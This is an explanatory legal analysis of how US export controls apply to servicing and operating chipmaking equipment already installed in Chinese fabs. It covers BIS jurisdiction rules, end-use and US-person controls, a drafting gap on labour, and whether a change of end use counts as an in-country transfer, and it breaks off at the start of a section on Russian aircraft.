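# US enforcement against the servicing and use of chipmaking equipment already installed in Chinese fabs

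## Chipmaking machines already in China and the rules that apply to them

US export controls on chipmaking equipment restrict who may supply Chinese chip factories, known as fabs, with the machines, parts, software and know-how for making advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Most of the relevant controls date from 2020 or later. By then Chinese fabs had already bought thousands of machines from American, Dutch and Japanese companies, and many of those machines are still running. The US government's power over these machines is much less clear than its power over new ones that have not yet been shipped.

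### One machine in a Shanghai fab

A typical case is an immersion lithography scanner, which projects circuit patterns through a film of water onto a silicon wafer. Suppose Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, has one in a Shanghai fab and owns it outright. The Dutch company ASML built the scanner. SMIC's technicians do the routine maintenance, and ASML's field engineers handle the harder jobs under a service contract.

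Such a machine has to align each layer of a chip with the last one to within a few nanometres. Heat and wear push it out of alignment, so engineers repeatedly measure and recalibrate it. Parts of the laser that supplies its light also wear out. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes these lasers in San Diego, so the Dutch machine contains American hardware. In an ordinary month, the fab may also need a software patch, a renewed licence key, or phone advice from someone who has seen the same fault elsewhere. The journalist Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, counts repairs, software updates and training as servicing. The term usually also covers installation and adjustment, on site or remotely.

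American export law distinguishes between kinds of servicing. A replacement laser part is a good, a patch is software, and advice given over the phone may count as technology. An engineer's labour doesn't fall into any of these categories.

### What the regulations control

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exports of commercial goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items (those with both civilian and military uses). They apply mainly to three kinds of movement, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines in part 734, *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is "a change in end use or end user of an item" within one foreign country. If Cymer ships a laser part from San Diego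 to Shanghai, that is an export. If ASML sends the same part from a warehouse in the Netherlands, that is a reexport, and if SMIC passes it on to another Chinese company, that is an in-country transfer.

A change in an item's end use is enough to count as an in-country transfer, even if the item does not change hands or leave the building.

People may deal in items under the EAR without a licence "unless the regulations affirmatively state such a requirement", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*. Lawyers therefore ask first whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that the United States claims jurisdiction over it, and then whether a rule requires a licence for that item, customer and use. Many goods are subject to the EAR but need no licence. The regulations also cover some conduct, so an item outside the EAR can still raise a problem.

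The conduct rules apply mostly to "US persons", roughly American citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. They may need a licence to help with certain activities abroad even when no American item is involved, so the rules can cover an engineer's labour. BIS can also issue orders that bar named people, whether American or foreign, from dealings under the EAR.

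### Three ways an item comes under the EAR

The simplest basis for US jurisdiction is US origin. Under section 734.3, American-made items are subject to the EAR "wherever located", with no time limit. An etching machine built in California and sold to a Shanghai fab in 2015 is still subject to the EAR, even if it needed no licence then and has not moved since.

American content can also bring a foreign-made machine under the EAR. For shipments to China, this usually happens when controlled American components make up more than 25% of the machine's value, a threshold called the *de minimis* level. Controlled components are, roughly, those that would themselves need a licence for the destination. A $60 million Dutch machine would therefore come under the EAR if it contained more than $15 million of them.

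The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has removed the US-content threshold for some chipmaking tools. For listed categories of advanced equipment bound for China, a single American-origin chip of a specified type can be enough to bring the equipment under US export controls, subject to exclusions. BIS also set a zero threshold for certain immersion scanners meant for advanced logic production, but it doesn't apply if the exporting country has its own controls on the machine. According to BIS, Japan added this equipment to its control list in July 2023 and the Netherlands did so in September 2024.

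The third route is the foreign direct product rule, which depends on how an item was made and can apply even if the item has no American content. A foreign-made item can come under the EAR because its maker used American technology or software, or because it was made in a plant whose essential equipment derives from American technology. Since December 2024, the versions for chipmaking equipment also cover a machine that contains something made in such a plant. Suppose a company in Singapore builds a listed deposition machine, which lays thin films on wafers, and fits it with a controller chip from a Taiwanese fab. If the fab made that chip on equipment derived from the specified American technology, the machine is subject to the EAR once the seller knows it is going to China. Since American tools are common in fabs everywhere, few modern machines would fall outside the rule for lack of such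 a component.

Two such rules apply to equipment. One covers listed advanced tools going to China, Macau or the other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the EAR). The other covers a longer list of tools but fewer customers: companies with a "Footnote 5" mark on the BIS blacklist described below, and anyone at a site in those countries that makes advanced logic or DRAM memory chips. Equipment covered by these rules does not always need a licence, because BIS exempts equipment shipped from certain allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. Much of the dispute about allied suppliers comes from that exemption.

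A US-made machine keeps its American origin permanently, but the status of a foreign-made one may depend on where it is going, who will receive it and what the seller knows. Those tests are awkward to apply to a scanner that arrived in 2018.

Servicing is more favourable to BIS because each new delivery is analysed separately. A spare part from San Diego is of US origin even if the Dutch machine it goes into falls below the 25% threshold. The threshold doesn't exempt American software that a supplier sends separately from the machine, so an American-written patch is subject to the EAR even when the scanner is not. But a patch written in the Netherlands with no American code would fall outside both foreign direct product rules for equipment, because they cover "commodities", which in the EAR means physical goods.

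It is harder to tell when the EAR covers advice. Under section 734.15, people can release technology through conversation or by letting a foreigner inspect an item. A proprietary American repair procedure is therefore still subject to the EAR when an engineer reads it out over the phone, though published manuals are not.

Licence keys have a provision of their own, section 734.19(b), which BIS added in December 2024. A key that lets a customer use software or hardware, or renews the right to use it, needs the same authorisation as the product. If the original sale needed no licence and BIS imposes a requirement afterwards, the new requirement applies to later keys. A fab could own a machine quite lawfully and still find that its supplier needs a licence to renew the key. (Keys that unlock dormant functions fall outside this provision.)

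### Restrictions by customer and by end use

BIS controls the most advanced tools by type and destination. Two other kinds of restriction matter more for maintaining older machines, because they can apply to ordinary parts.

The first set of rules depends on who the customer is. The Entity List names organisations to which suppliers may not send specified items without a licence. For SMIC, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whichever production line it is for. However, listed companies can have subsidiaries that are not listed. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that would extend the restrictions to any company that listed organisations own by 50% or more, then suspended it that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs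 the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed parent's ownership alone does not bring a fab under the restrictions if the fab belongs to a separate, unlisted subsidiary.

The second goes by end use, and here the central text is section 744.23, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. It concerns "advanced-node" chips: in outline, logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below or with non-planar transistors, NAND flash memory with at least 128 layers, and DRAM past set technical limits. What a supplier may send depends on what it knows about the site:

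- If it knows that the site makes advanced-node chips, it needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR that it knows the site will use to develop or produce chips. A plain American valve for a chipmaking machine would count.
- If it knows that the site makes chips but not whether they are advanced, it needs a licence for the chip-specific categories of equipment, materials, software and technology. The plain valve is free.
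- If it knows that the site makes only older kinds of chip, this part of the section requires no licence, though the Entity List or the controls on particular tools still might.

The middle case is unusual because a supplier's ignorance triggers a licence requirement, when it would normally help the supplier under a rule that depends on knowledge. Packaging and testing do not count as production here if they leave the chip's technology level unchanged. Footnote 5 companies are exempt from these provisions because they face separate restrictions under the Entity List.

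BIS can also require a licence before a supplier knows of a restricted use, by sending it an "is-informed" letter stating that a particular shipment or customer needs one because of the risk of such a use. Applications for Chinese-owned fabs generally face a presumption of denial. BIS presumes approval for fabs in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, such as the Xi'an plant owned by South Korea's Samsung. It decides case by case where an unrestricted foreign product does the same job as the American one, which accommodates the argument that a refusal would only give the sale to another supplier.

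For a delivery to violate Section 744.23, the supplier must have the relevant knowledge "at the time of export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)". If a company delivered a machine in 2019 for 28-nanometre production and the fab began making 7-nanometre chips on it in 2022, the 2019 delivery does not become a violation. Any case against the later production must be based on a new part, a new service visit, or a change of use that itself counts as a transfer.

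### The rules since 2020

In September 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told American suppliers by letter that they needed licences for specified shipments to SMIC, and in December 2020 it put the company on the Entity List. Broader controls followed in three steps, described in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In October 2022 BIS restricted certain chipmaking tools, created the end-use control and limited US persons' support for advanced chip production in China. In October 2023 it added more tools and extended the licence requirement to Macau and the rest of Country Group D:5. In December 2024 it added further tools, the two foreign direct product rules for equipment and the Footnote 5 mark. BIS adjusted the December 2024 package in January 2025 and appears to have issued no equipment rule of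 similar scope since. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January 2026, eased the review of some chip sales to China but did not change the equipment controls.

The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is also about chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. It also adds licence requirements for five countries, tightens the presumptions that contract chipmakers face when they export advanced logic chips, and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, an unenforced worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no changes on chipmaking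 equipment.

The November rule's treatment of data centres may still matter for fabs. If a data centre bought its chips for a permitted purpose and later starts serving Chinese companies on a large scale, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer that needs a licence. Morrison Foerster reads the rule as applying even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. The firm calls some of BIS's statements about the legal position of existing data centres "contestable". Section 744.23 has no comparable provision for a fab that starts making more advanced chips on its existing machines, so anyone arguing that this change also needs a licence has to rely on the general definition of a transfer.

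### Servicing and operating

US power over installed equipment raises separate questions for servicing it and for operating it. Servicing means someone supplies the fab with a part, a patch, advice or labour, so BIS usually has a new act by an identifiable supplier to examine. Operating means the fab runs wafers through a machine it already owns, which it can do without a supplier doing anything that day or anything crossing a border. The most obvious provision for a case against operating the equipment is General Prohibition Ten, which forbids anyone to "use" or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing of a violation connected with it.

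American suppliers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are the most exposed because they are US persons and much of what they send is of US origin. BIS has already penalised Applied Materials over shipments to SMIC. Foreign suppliers such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron are exposed where they use American parts, software or staff, or where a foreign direct product rule applies without an exemption. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Only the Chinese fabs operate the machines, and they are the hardest to punish because the people, the equipment and most of the records are in China.

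## What American companies and citizens may no longer do for Chinese fabs

A supplier that lawfully delivered a machine in 2019 has no continuing right to service it. Each new part, patch or piece of technical advice is a separate export, subject to the rules in force on the day it leaves. Section 744.23, the end-use control on advanced-node fabs, is the main provision for goods, software and technology. Section 744.6 covers work by US persons. Section 744.11 applies if the fab's owner is on the Entity List, and BIS reviews licence applications under the policy stated in that company's entry.

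### A service call on an American etcher

Suppose a California company sold a plasma etcher, which cuts trenches into wafers, to a Chinese-owned fab in 2019. The fab made 28-nanometre chips, and its owner was not on the Entity List and still isn't. The sale needed no licence. The fab has since opened a 7-nanometre line in the same building, and the supplier knows this. The etcher now cuts uneven trenches, and the fab asks the supplier for help.

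According to BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), a building that contains both a restricted and an unrestricted production line is a restricted facility as a whole. Two buildings on the same campus count separately, but the supplier has to take care that its parts or work go only to the unrestricted one. The etcher in this example therefore falls under the restrictions even if it still processes only 28-nanometre wafers.

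An American supplier needs a licence to send even a replacement vacuum-chamber seal to an advanced-node fab in China. The seal is EAR99, meaning it is subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of controlled items. Sending it through a distributor in a third country doesn't avoid this requirement. In its replies to industry comments, BIS (2023) wrote that the requirement applies to the original export if the exporter knows the item will ultimately go to a prohibited end use.

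BIS's guidance on repair parts is not as clear as it could be. Section 744.23 also contains a separate control on items for making chip equipment in China. In October 2023 BIS explained that this control leaves out replacement parts for a finished machine, since nobody is still "producing" that machine, and that the advanced-node control deals with such parts instead. Two months later, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) gave much the same answer but added that an EAR99 part built into a finished item for repair "does not meet the “production” or “development” criteria". That sentence more probably refers to production of the machine than to production of chips, which is what the advanced-node control concerns and what a seal in a working etcher is used for. Read alone, it could exempt every EAR99 repair part, even at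 an advanced fab, but a supplier that relied on that reading would be taking a large risk on one sentence of guidance.

An American-written software update needs a licence on the same terms. Exporters can often avoid individual applications by using licence exceptions, which are standing permissions in the EAR. Some cover replacement parts and software updates, but none overrides the advanced-node control. In 2023 BIS considered opening these exceptions for repairs and updates to chipmaking equipment. It decided there was no need, because the control on making equipment doesn't cover repairs. That reasoning is sound for an older fab, but an advanced one is still subject to the advanced-node control. In the same rule, BIS did keep exceptions for repairing and updating restricted AI chips.

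An update that improves a machine can need a licence even at a fab known to make only older chips. BIS treats such an upgrade as "development" of equipment, which the separate control covers if the part, software or technology is on the Commerce Control List. A temporary general licence allowed American and allied suppliers to carry on with the less sensitive items, but the 2023 rule set it to expire on 31 December 2025. Without it, such an upgrade needs an individual licence. In its answer, BIS gives no test for whether a patch restores a machine's performance or improves it.

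Technical advice can require a licence, for example when an engineer in California uses the company's proprietary manual to explain over the phone how to retune a tool's gas flow. Under the December 2023 answers, even EAR99 technology for maintenance or repair needs a licence if it is for use in making chips at an advanced-node facility. This applies even to old or routine procedures, as long as they are proprietary. BIS also warned that anyone who acquired technology in the United States, whatever their nationality, may need a licence to release it later to Chinese nationals, including after changing jobs.

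A Chinese fab can send an etcher's error logs to an engineer in California for remote diagnosis without a US licence, because the EAR's definitions of export and reexport exclude transmissions into the United States. The engineer needs a licence to send back a repair procedure, which is technology, or a corrected control file, which is software. If the engineer connects to the etcher and adjusts it directly, the need for a licence depends on whether the session transmits software or reveals technology to the fab, or whether the engineer is supplying only labour.

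### Labour and the gap in the drafting

The fab might also want an engineer on site. Suppose the engineer follows the fab's own manual to fit a seal and clean the chamber. The fab already has the seal from a lawful delivery, and the engineer supplies no part, software or know-how.

Section 744.6(c)(2) does not cover work on an etcher built in California, because such a tool is always subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The section, published in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, requires a licence for servicing or installation work connected with "any item, end use, or end user" that the paragraphs below it describe. Those paragraphs describe only items that are *not* subject to the EAR. Paragraph (c)(3), which sets the scope of the rule, likewise limits servicing to maintaining, repairing, overhauling or refurbishing "items not subject to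 the EAR".

Oddly, under these rules an American service company needs a licence to clean a foreign-made etcher that is outside the EAR, but apparently not to clean a US-made one beside it.

BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) traces section 744.6 to a presidential order of November 1994 against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. That older control covers Americans' assistance to such activities even when no item subject to the EAR is involved. For chip fabs, however, BIS wrote a rule that applies only when the item is outside the EAR. The drafters presumably expected the controls on goods, software and technology to cover American machines. Those controls mostly do, but they don't cover labour provided without any controlled goods, software or technology.

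BIS's own statements count against a wider reading of the rule that would cover servicing American machines. Its October 2022 answers list the covered activities and limit servicing to items not subject to the EAR. Asked a year later whether the rule went further, BIS called that list "exhaustive guidance" for the paragraph, and it has since written the same limits into the regulation. A company penalised under the wider reading could cite all of this in its defence. BIS could still argue for the wider reading, because the phrase "end use, or end user" adds little if servicing must always concern a foreign item, and the rule's purpose plainly extends to American machines.

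If the narrow reading is right, no general licence requirement applies to labour alone on an American machine. Section 744.23 needs an export, reexport or transfer of some item, and so does the Entity List. Three other provisions could still apply in particular cases:

- Section 744.6(b) forbids US persons to perform any service that they know may assist certain weapons programmes or Chinese military-intelligence users. It has no exception for items subject to the EAR. The government would have to show knowledge of that specific use, and knowing that a fab makes 7-nanometre chips would not be enough.
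- Under section 744.6(c)(1), BIS can notify a US person individually that a licence is required because an activity could involve such support. The definition of support includes servicing of any kind, so a notice to one supplier about one fab could close the gap there. BIS could also close it for everyone by amending the regulation.
- General Prohibition Ten applies if the engineer knows of a violation connected with the machine, such as an unlicensed part inside it.

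Most real service visits involve some export. An engineer who takes a laptop with American diagnostic software to China has exported the software, and one who demonstrates a proprietary procedure to the fab's technicians has released technology. A sensible company would therefore apply for a licence before sending anyone. The gap for visits without an export matters more in enforcement, because BIS would normally have to identify something the engineer supplied, not just prove that the visit took place.

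The December 2024 foreign direct product rules may also have widened the gap. On the narrow reading, section 744.6(c)(2) covers Americans' work only on items "not subject to the EAR", so it stops covering their work on a foreign machine if one of those rules makes the machine subject to the EAR. A supplier may therefore have to determine a foreign machine's legal status before it knows whether a repair visit needs a licence. Section 744.6(c)(2) would be simpler and stricter if it covered servicing any machine at an advanced-node fab, regardless of who built it.

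### Who needs a licence to do the work

The labour rule applies to US persons. The BIS definition of that term covers companies organised in the United States, including their foreign branches. A subsidiary incorporated in Shanghai or Singapore is a separate company under foreign law, so it falls outside the definition even if an American parent owns all of it.

An American supplier could therefore use a Chinese subsidiary with Chinese engineers to service foreign-made machines that are outside the EAR. However, any American part, software or proprietary procedure that the subsidiary uses still falls under section 744.23, which applies to people and companies of every nationality. If the American parent signed the service contract and performs it through the subsidiary, BIS could say that the parent is doing the servicing. American managers also need a licence to authorise a shipment of covered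 foreign items, even if someone else delivers them, but the regulation has no matching provision for authorising someone else's repair work.

In October 2023, BIS exempted individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in a listed partner country, such as the Netherlands or Japan, from the chip provisions of section 744.6. The exemption does not apply if a Chinese-headquartered entity owns most of the company. An American field engineer on ASML's Dutch payroll therefore needs no personal licence to repair a scanner that is outside the EAR.

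The exemption also covers staff of American companies, but BIS confirmed that it does not cover companies organised under US law. When a questioner asked how a company could act except through its employees, BIS replied that the exemption was meant to stop discrimination against Americans who work for allied firms. An American supplier's engineers are therefore not personally liable under this rule, but the supplier still needs a licence. The same applies to Cymer, ASML's American subsidiary.

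The restrictions still apply in full to Americans who work directly for a Chinese fab or toolmaker, including as freelancers. In the regulation's example, an American who takes jobs from several companies is exempt when working for an allied company but needs a licence to work for one based outside the partner countries. The exemption also does not free anyone from section 744.23. An American at ASML who passes on a controlled American repair procedure needs authorisation, as a Dutch colleague would.

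Clerical staff are exempt under the October 2022 answers and now under the regulation itself. They may arrange shipping, prepare financial documents or otherwise carry out a decision that someone else has made. A commenter asked BIS to assess eight kinds of office work, and in 2023 BIS cleared five of them for administrative staff:

- back-office services such as IT and human resources;
- order processing;
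- invoicing and collecting payment;
- legal advice on compliance;
- referring business to people who are not US persons.

BIS would not give a general answer on "management oversight" because the term could include the decision to ship. For chief executives and directors, it said it would look at what they knew or should have known, and warned that cutting off the information they normally receive could itself be a violation.

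Since 2023, the labour rule on advanced-node production has applied only to facilities whose owner or ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country the rule covers. So it does not require US persons to get a licence to service foreign-made machines outside the EAR at Samsung's Xi'an plant. Section 744.23 has no such ownership limit, so an American part for an advanced-node facility there still needs a licence.

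A further exclusion covers servicing at older fabs. Section 744.6 restricts supplying certain advanced foreign equipment to China whatever the end use, but this restriction does not cover installing or repairing that equipment unless the building also makes advanced-node chips. BIS applies the exclusion only to servicing, so an American company that may repair such a machine at an older fab may still need a licence to deliver another one.

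A supplier that doesn't know what kind of chips a fab makes can still need a licence to service foreign equipment in the chip-specific categories. It cannot rely on deliberate ignorance or on a customer's signed statement alone.

### The withdrawal of October 2022

BIS released the original controls, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October 2022. Six days later, Assistant Secretary Kendler told companies that the controls on US persons had taken effect on 12 October (*Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, 2022). Americans at allied companies had no exemption yet, and BIS did not post its written answers on clerical work and the meaning of "facility" until 28 October.

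Suppliers stopped work before settling the details. According to press reports that month, KLA and Lam Research suspended support for Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of NAND flash memory, and withdrew staff from the company. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it assessed the rule. Chinese fabs had to keep the affected machines running with whatever staff and parts they had.

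Some companies stopped more work than the law required. One commenter complained that the government had forced companies to end activities that the rule did not list. BIS replied that it "regrets that companies may have paused or ceased activities" that it had not restricted, and encouraged them to ask in future. Another company depended on permission to export parts and technology for making crystal pullers (machines that grow silicon ingots) in China. It reported that its engineers had been advised to cease all operations. BIS eased some of the disruption by issuing individual authorisation letters, valid for a year, to multinational fabs and to suppliers that made equipment or components in China. It later moved to ordinary licences and the temporary general licence.

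Suppliers were understandably cautious, because they had to judge within days whether each building made restricted chips, and each of their American employees could be personally liable. Withdrawing everyone was quicker than determining which fabs made those chips.

### What industry asked for and what BIS changed

BIS received 43 relevant comments on the October 2022 rule, which covered advanced chips and supercomputers as well as chipmaking equipment. The main objection to the labour rule was that the United States had acted alone. One commenter pointed out that no ally had told its citizens that helping an advanced Chinese fab could in itself count as support for weapons of mass destruction. Others said that the rule was far too broad for multinational companies with fabs in China, and that the meaning of "support" and "facilitation" was unclear. Suppliers also feared that customers would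 design out American products, and that licensing delays would lengthen the short delivery times on which they competed.

BIS accepted much of this in October 2023. The exemption for individual employees at least partly answered the complaint about allies. BIS reasoned that allied governments either had suitable controls or might introduce them. It also added the limit by headquarters and the exclusion for servicing at older fabs, and specified that the licence requirement applies only when a US person knows the relevant facts. For goods, it narrowed the control on making chip equipment in China to items on the Commerce Control List, so that provision no longer covered ordinary screws and tubing.

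Some changes worked against industry. BIS added "installation" to the definition of servicing to make clear that setting up a foreign-made machine at an advanced fab needs a licence. It also replaced the term "semiconductor fabrication facility" with a wider one, because some companies had read the old one as covering only the clean room. The new term can include buildings for late-stage product engineering if advanced production takes place there.

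BIS refused two requests that would have made servicing much easier. Several companies wanted a public list of restricted fabs, because two suppliers could investigate the same customer and reach opposite conclusions. BIS said it generally shared the preference for naming companies on the Entity List, but that any list would be incomplete and suppliers would still have to investigate. It also declined to exempt EAR99 parts for advanced fabs. It suggested that suppliers apply for a licence before they have an order, since a licence is generally valid for four years and they can then ship later orders immediately.

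One commenter wanted stricter rules, warning that Chinese chipmakers might resell equipment, or a whole production line, to a military manufacturer. It doubted that the US government could control what happened after delivery. In reply, BIS cited the existing licence requirements for such transfers and said that equipment exporters "typically have staff on-site" to help operate the machines. Restricting servicing can weaken that second safeguard, because if the engineers leave an advanced fab, the government loses some of the people best placed to notice that a machine has moved or changed use.

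A company can apply for a licence to resume restricted servicing, but BIS applies a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned fabs, for labour as well as goods. In 2023 the labour rule included a presumption of approval where a foreign-made item outside the EAR did the same job. The current rule provides only for case-by-case review where an unrestricted equivalent exists. BIS also considers "contract sanctity", meaning commitments the supplier made before the restrictions, so an old service agreement may help an application, though the company must still apply.

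## Whether a fab breaks US law by running machines it already owns

The licence rules for suppliers apply when they send a part, give advice or make a service visit. A fab may run a machine it bought years ago for weeks without any of these. The chipmaking controls in the EAR don't explicitly address whether a fab may make advanced-node chips on American equipment it already owns, so BIS would have to build a case from two general provisions: General Prohibition Ten, which forbids using or servicing an item with knowledge of a violation connected with it, and Section 734.16, which defines an in-country transfer.

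These provisions can be read together broadly or narrowly. On the broad reading, a fab that switches a machine from older chips to advanced ones has changed the machine's end use, which is an in-country transfer and needs a licence. If the fab has no licence, it commits a violation, and General Prohibition Ten then bars anyone who knows about the violation from using or servicing the machine. On the narrow reading, if a machine arrived lawfully and stays with its owner, neither a later rule nor the fab's decision to make different chips creates a violation.

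The two readings lead to the same result for most machines. Under both, a fab may not run a machine that was shipped without a required licence, but it may keep running one that has done the same work since a lawful delivery. The readings differ when a fab switches a machine to different work. In that case the broad reading fits the text of the regulations better, but BIS does not appear to have enforced it against a fab.

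### What General Prohibition Ten requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's General Prohibition Ten lists 16 kinds of conduct, including selling, financing, storage and "use", and ends with "otherwise service". The prohibition applies to people of any nationality, and no licence exception overrides it. But it covers only items subject to the EAR, and only people who know that a violation connected with the item has occurred, is about to occur or is planned.

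Running an etcher is plainly a way of using it. To show that the use is unlawful, BIS also needs a separate violation, such as an unlicensed delivery. The use can't serve as its own violation, or the prohibition would outlaw every use of every American product. Laws on handling stolen goods work in much the same way: keeping a bicycle in a shed is an offence only if somebody stole it and the shed's owner knows. (The separate violation could also involve the chips that the machine makes, which is the subject of BIS's 2025 guidance on Huawei chips.)

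The Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) explained, in a proposal to revise its definitions, that "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. A fab knows which chips it makes and usually knows how it obtained each machine. A visiting engineer may not know either, so whether a repair is a violation could depend on what the engineer knows.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long applied the prohibition to goods that are already abroad. *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008) records its reply to a commenter who objected that its rules on in-country transfers were extraterritorial. BIS agreed that they were and said its jurisdiction follows the item. As an example, it said that a person abroad who knew goods had been exported illegally could not deal with them in any way, including by servicing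 them. The ban in that example depends on the earlier illegal export. The commenter also called the transfer rules unenforceable, and BIS pointed to the export control officers it had posted to Beijing, Hong Kong and three other cities.

The wording has widened since 2022, when the prohibition covered an item "exported or to be exported". The current text also covers items that have been or will be reexported or transferred within a country. This change supports the broad reading a little, because the violation alleged under that reading takes place entirely inside China.

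Whether a foreign engineer can legally service a machine depends mainly on the machine's history. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2016) wrote that the EAR controls services as such only through the rules on US persons and General Prohibition Ten. A Chinese or Dutch engineer who brings no controlled parts, software or know-how can therefore repair an American etcher in Shanghai without a licence, unless the engineer knows of a violation connected with the machine or a BIS order bars the work.

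### The argument that a change of use is a transfer

Before 2016, a fab could not have made an in-country transfer on its own. The old definition, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) quoted it in 2015, required a shipment, transmission or release "from one person to another person" within a foreign country. BIS proposed to replace this with a change in end use or end user, saying the new wording would remove any ambiguity about whether such a change counted as a transfer.

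Four commenters objected that the new definition expanded the controls and covered changes that exporters could neither know about nor prevent. In the final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conceded that the old text had not explicitly mentioned end use, but kept the new wording because "a change in end use is nonetheless a material change". It added that, depending on the facts, the foreign party might be the one responsible for getting permission. The current definition, a single sentence in BIS's *Transfer (in-country)*, has no exception for an owner that keeps the item.

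Suppose a Chinese-owned fab that is not on the Entity List switches an American etcher from 28-nanometre to 7-nanometre chips in 2024. The broad reading applies the rules in this order:

1. Under section 734.16, the fab has made an in-country transfer because it has changed the etcher's end use. If only a change of owner or user counted, the words "end use" would add nothing to the definition.
2. General Prohibition Five forbids anyone to knowingly transfer an item subject to the EAR, without a licence, to an end use that part 744 restricts.
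3. Section 744.23 is in part 744. It restricts items for making chips at advanced-node sites and covers in-country transfers as well as exports.
4. The fab had no licence, so the switch was a violation. General Prohibition Ten then applies to every later wafer run and every later repair by someone who knows.

Under this argument, BIS would charge the fab for the switch, which the fab made when the rule was already in force, so the 2019 delivery does not become illegal retroactively.

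Goods that entered a country lawfully can still need a licence for later dealings. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to Russia in 2022, some goods were already in Russian warehouses, waiting for a buyer. BIS stated in *Savings Clause shipments related to the Russia Sanctions rule* (2022) that stock without an identified end user fell outside the transitional relief and needed a licence before it was transferred. This shows that BIS applies new rules to transfers of goods that had entered the country earlier. It doesn't settle whether a new use by the same owner is enough to require a licence, because the Russian case involved a new user.

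BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres also gives the broad reading some support, because it treats a change in whom the chips serve as an in-country transfer. A supporter of the broad reading would say the rule applies the existing meaning of section 734.16.

### The argument that the fab has done nothing unlawful

The same data-centre rule also supports the other side, because section 744.23 has nothing similar for fabs. A Chinese chipmaker could reasonably argue that it should not have had to infer from a general definition what BIS told data centres explicitly.

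BIS's 2016 explanation also fits machines exported under a licence better than those exported without one, because the agency reasoned from licences. When officials approve an export for a described end use, they approve only that use, and might have refused another. A standard condition of BIS licences therefore bars the holder from transferring the item within the country unless a licence or exception covers the transfer, or the new user and use would need no licence. If a fab received an etcher under a licence for 28-nanometre production, switching it to 7 nanometres would break that condition and be a violation even under the narrow reading.

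Many older machines needed no licence, so no official reviewed their end use and the fab has no approved use to depart from. In 2016, BIS may well have been thinking only of departures from an approved use, but the definition of a transfer does not distinguish between licensed and unlicensed goods. The standard licence condition even assumes that the ordinary rules govern a transfer to a new end use.

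On the broad reading, every change of end use is a transfer. SMIC is on the Entity List, so it needs a licence for in-country transfers of anything subject to the EAR, whatever the purpose. It would therefore have to apply before switching an American etcher from display drivers to power-management chips, even though both are made on old processes. BIS is unlikely to expect such an application.

Another problem is that BIS restricts a whole building if it contains one advanced line. Suppose a fab opens a 7-nanometre line on the upper floor while an etcher on the ground floor goes on making 28-nanometre chips. The etcher is now in a restricted facility. The test under section 744.23 is what the building makes, so the etcher's end use may have changed, even though most people would say it hasn't because the machine is doing the same job. Fabs also alternate batches of different products on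 the same machine, which makes it difficult to say on what day the end use changed.

The narrow reading is better supported on retroactivity. Section 744.23 depends on what a supplier knows at the time of the delivery or transfer, and BIS has usually treated new controls as applying to new acts. BIS said in its October 2022 answers that licences issued before the chip rule stayed valid until they expired, unless it acted against them individually. It also said that a foreigner who lawfully received technology before BIS created the new control categories needed no new permission for it. That last answer concerns knowledge, which cannot be returned as a machine can, so it applies to machines only by analogy.

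BIS has also said so expressly when it wanted to stop transactions already under way. Under its 2008 rule, if BIS tells a company that a shipment needs a licence under certain weapons-related controls, the company must stop even if the goods are in transit. The rule does not require a customer to stop using goods that have already arrived.

The broad reading is still more persuasive for a deliberate switch from unrestricted to restricted production after October 2022. It gives effect to both halves of the definition and uses a distinction that section 744.23 already makes. It could exclude the odd cases and still cover a deliberate switch. But a tribunal might want clearer notice than one sentence of definitions before punishing a company, especially if BIS had never applied that sentence to a factory.

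### The Russian aircraft of 2022

BIS's best-known use of General Prohibition Ten on equipment already abroad was against Russian airlines. On 24 February 2022, BIS began requiring a licence to send aircraft and aircraft parts to Russia. On 2 March it closed a licence exception that had let Russian-operated aircraft come and go without one. From then on, an aircraft under Russian ownership, lease or control needed a licence to fly into Russia if it was American-built, or foreign-built with more than 25% controlled American content.

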